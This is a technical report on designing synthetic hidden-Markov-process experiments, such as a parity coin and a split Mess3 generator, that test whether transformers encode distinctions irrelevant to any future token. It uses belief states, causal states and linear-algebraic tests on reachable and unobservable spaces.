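# Designing synthetic-process experiments that detect detached representations in transformers

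## What a detached representation would be in a next-token predictor

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or, in small experiments, single symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training scores only these probabilities. Yet researchers often find information inside trained transformers that has no bearing on the next token. A detached representation would be an extreme case of this, encoding a fact about how the data arose that the tokens so far reveal but that no future token depends on. Testing whether transformers form such representations requires an exact account of what information prediction needs.

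### Training, the residual stream and probes

At each position in a sequence, a next-token predictor assigns probabilities to the next token, given only the tokens so far. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the true conditional distribution of the next token, so "perfect predictor" has a definite meaning for any data source with a known distribution.

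The residual stream is the network's working memory. It holds one vector per position, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the position's vector. Attention is the operation that fetches information from the earlier positions. The vector after the last layer determines the output probabilities.

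A linear probe is a regression from such vectors to an independently known quantity, for example the contents of one square in a transcribed board game. If the probe predicts that quantity well on sequences not used to fit it, the vectors carry the quantity in an easily read form, though the network may not use it.

A growing body of work contradicts the reasonable expectation that the vector at a position holds only what helps predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) starts from this conflict. It calls a feature NTP-useless (NTP for next-token prediction) if some optimal predictor of the immediate next token does not compute it. One example is the position of game pieces that don't affect the set of possible next moves. The label is convenient but broad, since a piece that is irrelevant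 to this move may decide the game ten moves later. Distinguishing features that are irrelevant now from those that will never matter therefore takes more than this label.

### Processes, presentations and beliefs

A *process* is a probability distribution over token sequences, whatever mechanism produces them. One such mechanism is a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states and a matrix T^(x) for each token x. The entry in row i and column j of T^(x) is the probability that the model emits x and moves to state j, given that it is in state i. Any hidden Markov model that generates a process is a *presentation* of it.

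Every process has more than one presentation. Replacing one state of any model with two copies that have identical outgoing arrows, and splitting the incoming probability between them, doesn't change the distribution of sequences the model generates. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues, 2010) studies such alternative presentations of one process, including models with redundant states. A network is trained only on sequences, so nothing in its data favours the presentation that the experimenter wrote down.

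An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can still keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution η over the hidden states, written as a row vector. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for revising it when token x arrives:

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

Here 1 is a column of ones. The numerator lists, for each hidden state, the probability that the model emits x and ends in that state. The denominator is the sum of these probabilities, which is the probability of x under the old belief. Dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

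Their introductory example is the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a block of three tokens: a 0, a 1, then a random bit. It has three hidden states. S₀ always emits 0 and moves to S₁; S₁ always emits 1 and moves to S_R; S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to S₀. With the states in that order, the rows of the matrices are

T^(0) = [0, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0], [½, 0, 0]

T^(1) = [0, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1], [½, 0, 0]

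An observer who starts watching at a random time has the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If the first token is a 1, multiplying by T^(1) gives (1/6, 0, ⅓), which sums to ½, and dividing by that sum gives (⅓, 0, ⅔). The 1 was either the process's fixed 1 or its random bit. If the next token is a 0, multiplying by T^(0) gives (⅓, ⅓, 0), which sums to ⅔, so the new belief is (½, ½, 0). If the two tokens had come in the order 0, 1, the observer would know the state for certain, because only S₀ followed by S₁ can emit them. The table lists these results (own calculation from the matrices).

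| Tokens seen | Belief over S₀, S₁, S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

Three of the four beliefs give the same forecast for the next token, an even chance, but different forecasts for the token after it. An observer who kept only the next-token forecast would lose information needed one step later.

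The belief determines the probability of future strings of any length, not just two tokens. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) writes the probability of a future string w as ηT^(w)1, where T^(w) is the product of the matrices for its tokens in order, so equal beliefs give every future string the same probability. Different beliefs can also give the same probabilities. In a model with a duplicated state, an observer might have reason to think the generator is in one copy rather than the other, but this would not change the probability of any future string.

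### What perfect prediction has to keep apart

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, avoid having to choose a presentation by defining states from histories. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* exactly when they give the same probability distribution over the whole future. Causal states are the limit of a repeated sorting that first groups histories by their distribution over the next token, then splits each group by the distribution over the next two tokens, then the next three, and so on. In the Zero-One-Random process, the histories "1, 0" and "0, 1" are grouped together in the first pass and separated in the second. The definition doesn't refer to hidden states, so causal states depend only on the process and not on how it is presented. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*,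 recently used this independence to define what a world model is a model of.

Causal states also draw only the distinctions between histories that perfect prediction requires. By construction, knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire history. If another grouping of histories predicts equally well at every length, none of its groups can combine histories from two causal states. The forecast from such a group would be a mixture of two different distributions, which is more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so the grouping would predict worse at some length. Each group must therefore lie inside a single causal state (ignoring histories of probability zero), and the grouping needs at least as many bits of memory as the causal states do. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that a grouping that predicts equally well with exactly as much memory is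 the same as the causal states, apart from its labels.

An optimal predictor cannot merge causal states, but it can split them arbitrarily finely and predict just as well. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that one could trivially elaborate a model's internal states without changing the process it generates, and that its memory would then grow without bound. Next-token loss does not penalize this extra memory. The theory of optimal prediction therefore allows detached representations, but only an experiment can show whether a given network has any.

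The claim that a predictor must distinguish every causal state fits a model that carries only a single state forward. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so it can distinguish the states later. Shai and colleagues say that the implication is fairly direct for recurrent networks but "much less obvious" for transformers. They hypothesize that the information needed to predict the whole future must be present across the layers at each position. A causal distinction missing from one particular vector is therefore not evidence that the model predicts poorly.

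### Inaccessible, idle and deferred distinctions

Using causal states, we can ask precisely whether a trained transformer encodes distinctions between generator states that are never needed for prediction. Some of these distinctions are not worth looking for.

An observer might see only a café's running list of orders. The café has two identical coffee machines, and the list is the same whichever one is on. Which machine is on is an *inaccessible* difference, because the tokens seen so far carry no information about it beyond what the causal state already gives. The observer can tell from the list whether the café has sold an odd or even number of coffees since opening, but this doesn't affect what customers order. That difference is *idle*, because the history reveals it and the causal state does not, yet it changes no future token probability. If somebody orders a birthday cake for collection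 on Saturday, the next entry is as likely to be a flat white as before, but Saturday's entries will differ. That difference is *deferred*, because it leaves the next-token distribution unchanged but alters the distribution of some later token.

The café's odd-or-even count can be written as a simple mathematical process. A generator with two hidden states, Even and Odd, starts in Even and repeatedly tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability p (0 < p < 1) and 0 otherwise. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. After the tokens 1, 1, 0, 1, the belief update puts all the probability on Odd. The next toss still shows 1 with probability p, as it does after every other history, so the process has a single causal state and a perfect predictor needs no memory. A predictor that also tracked the parity of the ones would store about one extra bit in the long run and reach exactly the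 same loss.

Parity is idle here because the observer knows the starting state. If the generator instead starts in Even or Odd with equal probability, the observer's belief stays at (½, ½) after every token. The states and transitions are the same, but the difference between the states is now inaccessible to the observer (own derivation in both cases). In less transparent models, an algebraic test on the matrices and the starting distribution can tell the two cases apart.

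No probe can recover an inaccessible distinction better than the causal state allows, because a network's activations are a function of its weights and the tokens it has read. A probe that seems to do so points to a mistake in the experiment. Networks should represent deferred distinctions quite often because, as Shai and colleagues explain, any difference between two distributions over the whole future may become a difference in the next-token distribution after further tokens, and a model that had dropped it would then have a higher loss. Their experiment on the Random-Random-XOR process, where many beliefs share a next-token forecast, supports this. That reason doesn't apply to idle distinctions, because dropping one never raises the loss. Rofin and colleagues' label "NTP-useless" covers both idle and deferred distinctions. Their game pieces seem mostly deferred, so finding them represented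 in a network would be little evidence of detachment.

Much the same is true of the positive results on belief states. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs of an ideal observer. The map recovered the fractal pattern that those beliefs form. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the recovered points collapsed to the centre, so the regression had not simply imposed the shape. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting generators and recovered the belief about each one, with at least 99.2 per cent of the variance explained. When they overwrote one belief with another inside the network, the predictions shifted accordingly. These results are good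 evidence that transformers encode beliefs that matter to prediction. But in Mess3, different beliefs give different next-token forecasts, so the experiment could not have shown whether a network also keeps distinctions that don't affect its predictions.

### The word "detached"

A detached representation is defined operationally here as an encoding of an idle distinction beyond what the architecture, the raw tokens and the causal state supply. These baselines are needed because a probe might succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Parity, for example, is a function of the tokens, and a network with random weights already computes many nonlinear functions of its tokens, so a flexible enough probe might recover the parity of a short sequence from an untrained network.

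*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) similarly replaces a loosely used term with criteria that an experimenter can check. Those criteria are for a network that learns and uses its world model, whereas a detached representation need not be useful for anything.

*Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) used the word "detached" earlier, in the study of animal minds. In its examples, a cat that hears a crunch in the closet and expects a mouse has a cued representation, while a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill to make a fishing stick has a detached one. Gärdenfors requires a detached representation to be independent of the present or recent situation, whereas the criterion here is that it be independent of future tokens. A network that worked out parity from the tokens it had just read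 would count as cued in his sense.

### Why the data have to be synthetic

A distinction is idle if it changes no future probability, however remote. Nobody can check this for ordinary text, because without the true distribution, a feature that looks useless may have a use nobody has noticed. For example, whether a page has so far contained an odd or even number of commas could help slightly to predict the next comma if the writer balances clauses in pairs, even though the distinction seems idle. For a small hidden Markov model, we can use the matrices to calculate the causal states and determine whether a distinction is idle.

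Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they note that computing exact belief states becomes intractable as the generating structure and the context grow. Two recent papers move towards realistic language while keeping a known hidden variable. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a corpus written by a language model under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states. An optimal observer with access to that model supplies the correct beliefs, and a student model trained on the text alone tracks a noisier version of them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that belief states can be decoded linearly from the activations of already trained models when their input comes from a hidden Markov model.

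Neither design can test for idle distinctions as it stands. In the planted corpus, the observer's beliefs concern the planted variable, but the causal states of the surrounding prose are unknown. An off-the-shelf language model learned from text that no one can write down as a process, and what its training required depends on that text, not on the prompt. A small transformer trained from scratch on the parity coin avoids both problems because the process has one causal state and the optimal prediction is the same at every position.

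## Checking that a generator distinction can be tested at all

With p set to ½, as it is from here on, the parity generator produces exactly the same distribution of sequences as a fair coin with no hidden state. A trained network's weights depend only on its training data and on random choices such as the initial weights, so any given outcome of training is equally likely under either generator. Therefore, no measurement on the network can reveal which one the experimenter ran (own argument). If a measurement seems to reveal it, the generator's state has leaked into the data. For example, if the experimenter kept only ten-token sequences that end in Even, the tenth token would be predictable from the parity of the first nine, and the process would no longer be a fair coin.

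A finite number of comparisons can show whether two generators produce the same process. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, proves a classical bound that he credits to Azaria Paz. If two hidden Markov models with r and s states give the same probability to every string of up to r + s − 1 tokens, they agree on all strings. The plain coin has one state and the parity generator has two, so comparing strings of two tokens is enough. Both models give each of the four two-token strings a probability of ¼, so they produce the same process.

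An experiment can test whether the network encodes a particular function of the token history that the larger generator tracks and the causal state does not. For the coin, this function is the parity of the number of ones seen so far, which depends only on the tokens, whichever generator produced them. The larger generator provides a finite rule for updating the function and a way to prove that no forecast depends on it.

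### Reachable beliefs and differences that no forecast shows

The belief before the first token is η₀, and a word is any finite string of tokens, including the empty string. Two sets of row vectors determine whether a generator contains anything worth testing.

- R, the *reachable space*, consists of all weighted sums of the vectors η₀T^(w), one for each word w. The weights may be negative. Every belief that some history can produce lies in R.
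- N, the *unobservable space*, consists of all vectors v for which vT^(w)1 = 0 for every word w.

Because a belief η gives a future word w the probability ηT^(w)1, two beliefs give the same forecasts exactly when their difference lies in N. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) removes this redundancy by treating vectors that differ by an element of N as equal. This leaves the *minimal predictive vector*, the shortest list of numbers from which every forecast follows by a fixed linear formula. These numbers can themselves be forecasts, as in *Predictive State Representations* (2012), which defines a system's state as a set of predictions about the outcomes of possible observations, without referring to anything hidden.

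Suppose that R∩N = {0}. If two beliefs in R have the same minimal predictive vector, their difference lies in both R and N, so the beliefs are equal. The linear map from beliefs to minimal predictive vectors is therefore one-to-one on R, and some fixed matrix reverses it there. If a linear probe recovers the minimal predictive vector from a network, multiplying the probe's output by that matrix gives the beliefs over the larger generator's states. Decoding those beliefs would therefore not be evidence that the network represents anything beyond what it needs for prediction (own derivation).

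An idle distinction, by contrast, requires two histories with the same causal state but different beliefs. The difference between those beliefs is nonzero and lies in both R and N. A generator with R∩N = {0} therefore has no idle distinction, so there is no point in training a network on it to look for one.

A non-zero R∩N doesn't guarantee an idle distinction, though. R contains every weighted sum of beliefs, and the sum that falls in N may involve three or more of them. Take a process with tokens 0, 1 and 2 in which the last token alone determines the probabilities of the next:

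| Last token | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Even when R∩N is not zero, the experimenter still has to find two actual histories whose beliefs differ by an element of N. Suppose the hidden state is the last token, and the bottom row of the transition matrix is the average of the two rows above it (own example). The vector (1, 1, −2) then lies in both R and N, but the three rows differ, so each hidden state is its own causal state and no distinction between them is idle.

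This search is easy when the generator is *unifilar*, meaning that the current state and the emitted token determine the next state. If such a generator starts in a known state, each history determines the current state, so only finitely many pairs of states need checking. Other generators, such as Mess3, can have infinitely many beliefs. For these generators, a computer search through short histories may find a suitable pair but cannot show that none exists.

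The two histories should also have the same length. If the coin's hidden bit flipped at every token, it would be idle, but the position in the sequence would determine it. Transformers usually receive the position as input, so finding that bit in one would not be evidence of detachment.

### Computing the two spaces

There are infinitely many words, but R and N follow from finitely many of them. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, gives the procedure for a broader class of models that includes hidden Markov models. To find R:

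1. Put η₀ in a list and in a queue.
2. Take the first vector out of the queue and multiply it on the right by each T^(x) in turn.
3. If a product is not a weighted sum of the vectors already in the list, add it to the list and to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The list is then a basis of R.

A generator with n hidden states has n-dimensional beliefs, so the list contains at most n vectors, and the words that produce them are at most n − 1 tokens long. The number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of n. To find N, the experimenter starts instead from the column of ones, 1, and multiplies on the left by each T^(x). This gives a basis for the space of all columns T^(w)1. N consists of the row vectors whose product with each column in that basis is zero.

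The size of R∩N also follows from the probabilities of words. Let H be the infinite table with a row for each past word x and a column for each future word y, whose entry is the probability of x followed by y. As Kiefer shows, H is the product of a matrix with rows η₀T^(x) and a matrix with columns T^(y)1. The rows of the first matrix span R, and multiplying by the second removes exactly the part of R that lies in N. It follows (own derivation) that

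dim(R∩N) = dim R − rank H

The rank of H is the same for all presentations of a process and equals the length of the minimal predictive vector. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) states that a model with n states is minimal exactly when H has rank n, and that minimal models are unique up to a change of basis. "Minimal" here means smallest among all linear models, including those with negative entries that no hidden Markov model could have. A minimal generator always has R∩N = {0}, since R can't have more than n dimensions.

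The Zero-One-Random process is a convenient first trial. With the states in the order S₀, S₁, S_R, the procedure for N starts from (1, 1, 1). Multiplying by T^(0) gives (1, 0, ½), which is linearly independent of the first vector. Multiplying (1, 1, 1) by T^(1) gives (0, 1, ½), which is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, ½) and so adds nothing new. Multiplying (1, 0, ½) by T^(0) gives (0, 0, ½), which is independent of the first two vectors. The three independent columns span the three-dimensional space, so N contains only zero, and no start can make anything idle.

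In this case, a formula also recovers the beliefs from the forecasts. Let P(0) be the probability that the next token is 0, and P(00) the probability that the next two tokens are both 0. The belief in S_R is 2P(00), the belief in S₀ is P(0) − P(00), and the belief in S₁ is the remainder. After a single 1, the forecasts are P(0) = ⅔ and P(00) = ⅓, which give beliefs of ⅔ in S_R, ⅓ in S₀ and 0 in S₁, the same as the belief update gave (own calculation).

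The same steps separate deferred distinctions from idle ones. If the procedure had stopped at one-token words, the vector (1, 1, −2) would still have looked unobservable. This vector is twice the difference between the beliefs after "1, 0" and "0, 1", the two histories that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. Adding the column (0, 0, ½), which comes from the word 00, makes the difference detectable.

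Words of n − 1 tokens always suffice, so if a difference between beliefs does not affect the probabilities of the next n − 1 tokens, it will not affect the probabilities of any longer continuation either. Some generators need words of the full length. Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ, has a five-state generator. Word lengths 0 to 4 contribute one new column each, so N = {0}, but showing this requires the four-token words (own calculation). The beliefs that Shai and colleagues decoded from a network trained on this process were therefore linear functions of forecasts, so that experiment, like the one on Mess3, could not have revealed an idle distinction.

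The calculation should use exact fractions. If the coin showed 1 with probability 0.5001 in Even and 0.4999 in Odd, parity would affect the forecast and N would be {0}, but a program that rounds to three decimals would report the two states as indistinguishable. Kiefer assumes rational numbers in his running times, and suggests keeping the basis vectors perpendicular to one another if numerical stability is a concern. Even with exact fractions, the result is all-or-nothing, and the dimension of R∩N doesn't measure how far a nearly idle variable is from being idle.

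### The parity coin under the test

With the states in the order Even, Odd, the matrices of the parity generator are

T^(0) = [½, 0], [0, ½]

T^(1) = [0, ½], [½, 0]

Both matrices turn the column (1, 1) into (½, ½), a multiple of itself, so the procedure for N stops immediately with one column. N consists of all multiples of (1, −1). Another 0 turns (1, −1) into (½, −½) and another 1 turns it into (−½, ½), both of which still sum to zero. So the difference between Even and Odd has no effect on any forecast, however many tokens follow.

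Whether the history can be used to tell the two states apart depends on the starting distribution. If the generator starts in Even, η₀ is (1, 0), and after a 1 the belief is (0, 1). These two vectors span the whole plane, so R has two dimensions and contains N. Every entry of H is ½ raised to the combined length of the two words, so all its rows are multiples of one another and its rank is 1. The formula gives dim(R∩N) = 2 − 1 = 1. The histories "0" and "1" have the same length and the same causal state but lead to different beliefs, so the distinction is idle. Because the coin is fair, the parity carries exactly one bit after every toss.

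If the starting odds are even, the belief stays at (½, ½). R then has one dimension and R∩N is {0}, as it must be for an inaccessible bit.

Between these extremes, the belief might start at (q, 1 − q). Each 1 then swaps the two entries. R has two dimensions for every q except ½, so the distinction counts as idle even when the history reveals very little about it. The information the history gives about the hidden bit is one bit minus the entropy of the starting belief. For q = 0.9 this is 0.53 bits, and for q = 0.51 it is 0.0003 bits (own calculation). An experimenter should calculate this information as well as the dimension.

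A known start is not enough by itself. Two copies of the coin with no transitions between them would have the same N as the parity generator, but an observer who knew the starting copy would never change its belief, so R∩N would be {0}. Parity gives the network something to track because the tokens move the generator back and forth between its two states.

The probe's target must be parity counted from the first token the network sees. If an experimenter generates a single long sequence starting from Even and cuts training sequences out of it at random places, the hidden state at the first token of each is equally likely to be Even or Odd. The network then cannot recover parity counted from the start of the long sequence, although parity counted from the first visible token is still a function of what it reads. Even if the network computed this second parity perfectly, a probe fitted to the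 generator's recorded hidden states would be right only half the time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network has no such representation.

### Rival presentations of one process

Crutchfield and colleagues arrange the presentations of a process in a nested hierarchy, with the causal-state machine (ε-machine) at its core. Their running example is the Golden Mean process. After a 1, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. The process has two causal states, "last token was 1" and "last token was 0", and the entropy of the distribution over them is 0.918 bits.

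One of its rival presentations has three states and holds 1.585 bits. It splits the first causal state by whether the latest 1 followed a 1 or a 0. The extra ⅔ of a bit is idle, because the history determines it and both halves have the same outgoing probabilities. Unlike parity, it can be tracked without knowing the starting state, because an observer can identify the generator's state from the first 0.

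It would still make a poor experiment because the distinction depends only on the last two tokens, whereas parity depends on every token since the start. One step later, the generator's state no longer carries the distinction. Attention can fetch a token from two places back without any training on the distinction, so the raw tokens would already provide it (own assessment).

Some presentations further out in the hierarchy have states that the observer cannot identify from any history. In one version of the Golden Mean process, every history, however long, leaves exactly two states possible. Crutchfield and colleagues define *gauge information* as the uncertainty about the state that remains when the entire past and future are known, which here is one bit. They describe acquiring it as a "one-time" requirement in a unifilar presentation, because an observer who has learned the state once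 can follow it from then on. This happens in the parity coin when the experimenter fixes the starting state. Their framework excludes this step because they assume the observer doesn't know the starting conditions, so within that framework the coin's hidden bit is always gauge information.

The outermost class contains presentations that are not unifilar. Their states can hold *oracular information*, which is information about the future that cannot come from the past. For example, a fair coin's generator might choose each token one step in advance and store it in its hidden state. Someone who saw the state would know the next token, but the tokens so far reveal nothing about it (own example). This difference is more strongly inaccessible than the coin's gauge bit, because the observer cannot recover it from the history and knowing it would improve the forecast.

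The table shows the test results for the generators discussed so far (own calculations). All of them except the parity coin start from their long-run distribution over hidden states.

| Generator | Hidden states | dim R | Rank of H | dim(R∩N) | Idle distinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-One-Random | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | none |
| Golden Mean, causal states | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Golden Mean, three states | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | whether the last 1 followed a 0 |
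| Coin that chooses in advance | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Parity coin, even odds at the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Parity coin, known start | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | parity of the ones |
| Three-token chain | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |

### What data can identify about a generator

Many theorems on recovering a hidden Markov model from the distribution of its output may seem to conflict with this. Wieczyński surveys several. One, by Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, shows that the distribution of three consecutive tokens determines the model up to the names of the hidden states. It assumes that the number of states is known, that the transition matrix has full rank, and that no state's distribution over tokens is a weighted sum of the others'.

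Those conditions exclude the redundant generators that matter here. The theorem concerns models in which each state has its own distribution over tokens and the next state doesn't depend on the token emitted. The parity coin fits this form if each state records both the parity and the last token, which makes four states. With only two tokens, at most two distributions can be independent in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't apply. More generally, no theorem could recover the parity generator from its output, because the plain coin has the same output.

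In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) ask whether the best possible predictor determines the model behind the data, a question closer to how a network is trained. For models with discrete tokens, they prove that predicting one token from one other token isn't enough, by constructing two different models with the same optimal predictor. Combining four such pairwise tasks doesn't help. Predicting two tokens jointly from a third does identify the model up to relabelling, under full-rank conditions like those above. Richer prediction tasks can therefore reveal more about a generator, but only until they determine the distribution of sequences, which a perfect next-token predictor with access to the full history already does.

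No full-rank condition is necessary for causal-state machines. In *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, Travers and Crutchfield (2011) prove that if a finite unifilar generator can reach every state from every other, and no two states have the same future, then it is identical, except for state names, to the machine built from the causal states of its own output. An experimenter can therefore confirm by inspection that a proposed machine is the causal-state machine. The parity generator meets every condition except the requirement that no two states have the same future.

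This uniqueness holds only among unifilar generators. A process may have a smaller presentation that is not unifilar, and its minimal predictive vector may have fewer entries than the process has causal states. For example, the three-token chain has three causal states but a rank of 2. "The minimal model of the data" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the class of models.

Building matched controls requires knowing how long the compared words must be to establish that two processes are equal. For causal-state machines with at most N states, Wieczyński shows that comparing the probabilities of words of length 2N − 1 is always enough. He also derives a bound that depends on how quickly some word reveals each state and how quickly the states' futures diverge. For binary machines whose states are the last m tokens, each with a different next-token probability, this bound is 2m + 2 tokens,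 while the bound from counting states is 2^(m+1) − 1. With m = 5, the bounds are 12 and 63. For every m, he also constructs two such machines whose probabilities agree for all words of length m but differ for some words of length m + 1, so a control that matches the original on single tokens and pairs may still be a different process.

All these results concern exact probabilities, and Wieczyński notes that identifiability alone does not control sampling error. Two presentations of the coin give the same distribution of training data, but any finite sample departs from it. In a fixed set of 10,000 sequences, the frequency of 1 at a given position will typically differ by about one percentage point between sequences with even and odd parity so far (own calculation). A network that sees the same sequences repeatedly could use this chance difference to lower its training loss slightly, so parity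 would help predict the data it was trained on. Drawing new sequences for every training step removes this advantage.

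## Building processes with redundant hidden variables

A network trained on fair coin flips only has to learn to give each outcome a probability of one half, so it may fail to encode parity simply because it never learned to combine tokens. Processes with more structure avoid this problem, but an experimenter who adds a redundant variable to one has to check again that the variable doesn't help predict future tokens.

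### Splitting a state of Mess3

The Mess3 generator has hidden states A, B and C, and three tokens with the same names. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2δ, or moves to each of the other two with probability δ. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability β = (1 − α)/2. Every entry of a token matrix is a transition probability times an emission probability. Shai and colleagues used α = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, so the entry for staying in A and emitting A is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

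The experimenter splits state A of Mess3 into two copies, A₁ and A₂, with the same distribution over future tokens, which leaves the process unchanged. With the states ordered A₁, A₂, B, C, the unobservable space N consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0, 0), because Mess3 has N = {0} before the split. Whether the copy can be inferred from the token history depends on how the generator selects between A₁ and A₂. The derivations throughout this part are this report's own.

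Suppose each step ending in A, including one that stays there, leads to A₁ with a fixed probability r and to A₂ otherwise. The tokens then carry no information about the copy. Every belief's weight on A is divided in the ratio r to 1 − r, so R has three dimensions, R∩N is {0} and the split is inaccessible. This requires the starting distribution to have the same ratio. If the generator always starts in A₁, R has four dimensions and R∩N has one, but the extra dimension comes only from the belief before the first token. After one token the ratio returns to r to 1 − r, so there is still nothing to decode.

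The copy can instead record where the process came from. Arrivals from B go to A₁, arrivals from C go to A₂, and a step that stays in A keeps the copy. For a given token, let a, b and c be the probabilities of emitting it on arrival in A, B and C. The rows of its matrix are

- from A₁: [(1 − 2δ)a, 0, δb, δc]
- from A₂: [0, (1 − 2δ)a, δb, δc]
- from B: [δa, 0, (1 − 2δ)b, δc]
- from C: [0, δa, δb, (1 − 2δ)c]

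A history that favours B over C now makes A₁ more likely than A₂ one step later. R has four dimensions, the rank of H is still 3, and dim(R∩N) = 1.

For many parameter values, no two histories of Mess3 share a causal state, so every difference between histories affects predictions of future tokens, however the experimenter splits the hidden states. Just before a token arrives, the forecast probability of each state lies between δ and 1 − 2δ. If αδ is greater than β(1 − 2δ), as it is for α = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the state that matches the latest token always has the largest belief, so the belief identifies that token. Undoing the update, which is possible unless δ = ⅓, gives the previous belief, which identifies the token before, and so on back to the start. The parameters that Shai and colleagues used don't satisfy the inequality, but all 27 three-token histories still lead to different beliefs.

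In practice, old tokens affect the belief so little that a network of finite precision could hardly use the difference. But the experimenter still can't run the cleanest test, which is to train a decoder only on histories that share a causal state. That test needs many histories per causal state, and here each state would contain only one.

Setting α = 1 solves this. Each token then identifies the current state, so the causal state is the last token. The histories "B, A" and "C, A" have the same causal state but lead to different copies. R∩N again has one dimension, and the distinction between the copies doesn't affect prediction. With δ = 0.05, a run of A's lasts ten tokens on average, so the network would have to remember what preceded the run for about that long. The two versions of the split correspond to the doubled and three-state presentations of the Golden Mean process in Crutchfield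 and colleagues.

A better way to keep Mess3's fractal beliefs is to run an independent parity coin alongside it. Each visible token then represents one Mess3 token and one toss, which makes six tokens. The matrix for each pair is the tensor product of the Mess3 matrix and the coin matrix, so each entry of the first multiplies a full copy of the second. With a known starting parity, R has 3 × 2 = 6 dimensions and H has rank 3 × 1 = 3, so dim(R∩N) = 3. After ten tokens, each Mess3 history can occur with 1,024 toss sequences, all leading to the same causal state, with half ending in even parity and half in odd (own derivation).

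*Transformers learn factored representations* bundled five generators into single tokens in this way, three of them Mess3 processes. The network saw 432 unrelated symbols and a start symbol. Its activations still settled into about ten dimensions, enough for a separate belief about each part, rather than the 242 that a joint belief could occupy. Every part of that process mattered to prediction, so the experiment did not test parts that don't affect prediction. But the result suggests that in the Mess3-and-coin process, a network that keeps only what it needs for prediction should use two dimensions, and one that also tracks parity should use three.

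### Keeping records of random tokens

Parity is one of many variables that record something about tokens drawn independently at random. The draws never depend on the variable, so every hidden state gives the same distribution over future tokens, and H has rank 1. N then contains every vector whose entries sum to zero. The variable is idle if histories of equal length can lead to different known states.

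A latch records which of two marker tokens came last. Let the tokens be *up*, *down* and *blank*, with probabilities m, m and 1 − 2m. With the states in the order Up, Down, the matrices are

T^(up) = [m, 0], [m, 0]

T^(down) = [0, m], [0, m]

T^(blank) = [1 − 2m, 0], [0, 1 − 2m]

Any *up* sets the belief to (1, 0), and any *down* sets it to (0, 1), whatever it was before. R has two dimensions, dim(R∩N) = 1, and the experimenter doesn't need to fix the starting state.

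A permutation state records the order of three objects, initially KLM. The token *swap* exchanges the first two objects and *turn* moves the last one to the front, each with probability ½. Each token has a six-by-six matrix, and the only nonzero entry in each row is a ½ in the column of the new order. If the starting order is known, R has six dimensions, so dim(R∩N) = 5. If all six orders are equally likely at the start, R has one dimension and the variable is inaccessible.

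The order of the tokens matters. *Swap* then *turn* takes KLM to LKM and then MLK, while *turn* then *swap* takes it to MKL and then KML. The choice of tokens also matters, because if both exchanged two objects, each step would switch between the three arrangements reachable by an even number of exchanges and the three reachable by an odd number. The position in the sequence would then rule out half of the six arrangements (own derivation).

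| Variable | Hidden states | Known start needed | dim(R∩N) | Do the token counts determine it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latch | 2 | no | 1 | no, but they correlate with it |
| Parity | 2 | yes | 1 | yes |
| Permutation | 6 | yes | 5 | only whether it is even or odd |

### Too easy or too hard

These variables are algebraically equivalent, but some are easier for a network to learn than others. An easy variable may be decodable from the tokens before any training, so decoding it after training proves little. The network may never learn to represent a hard one, even in a process where doing so would improve its forecasts.

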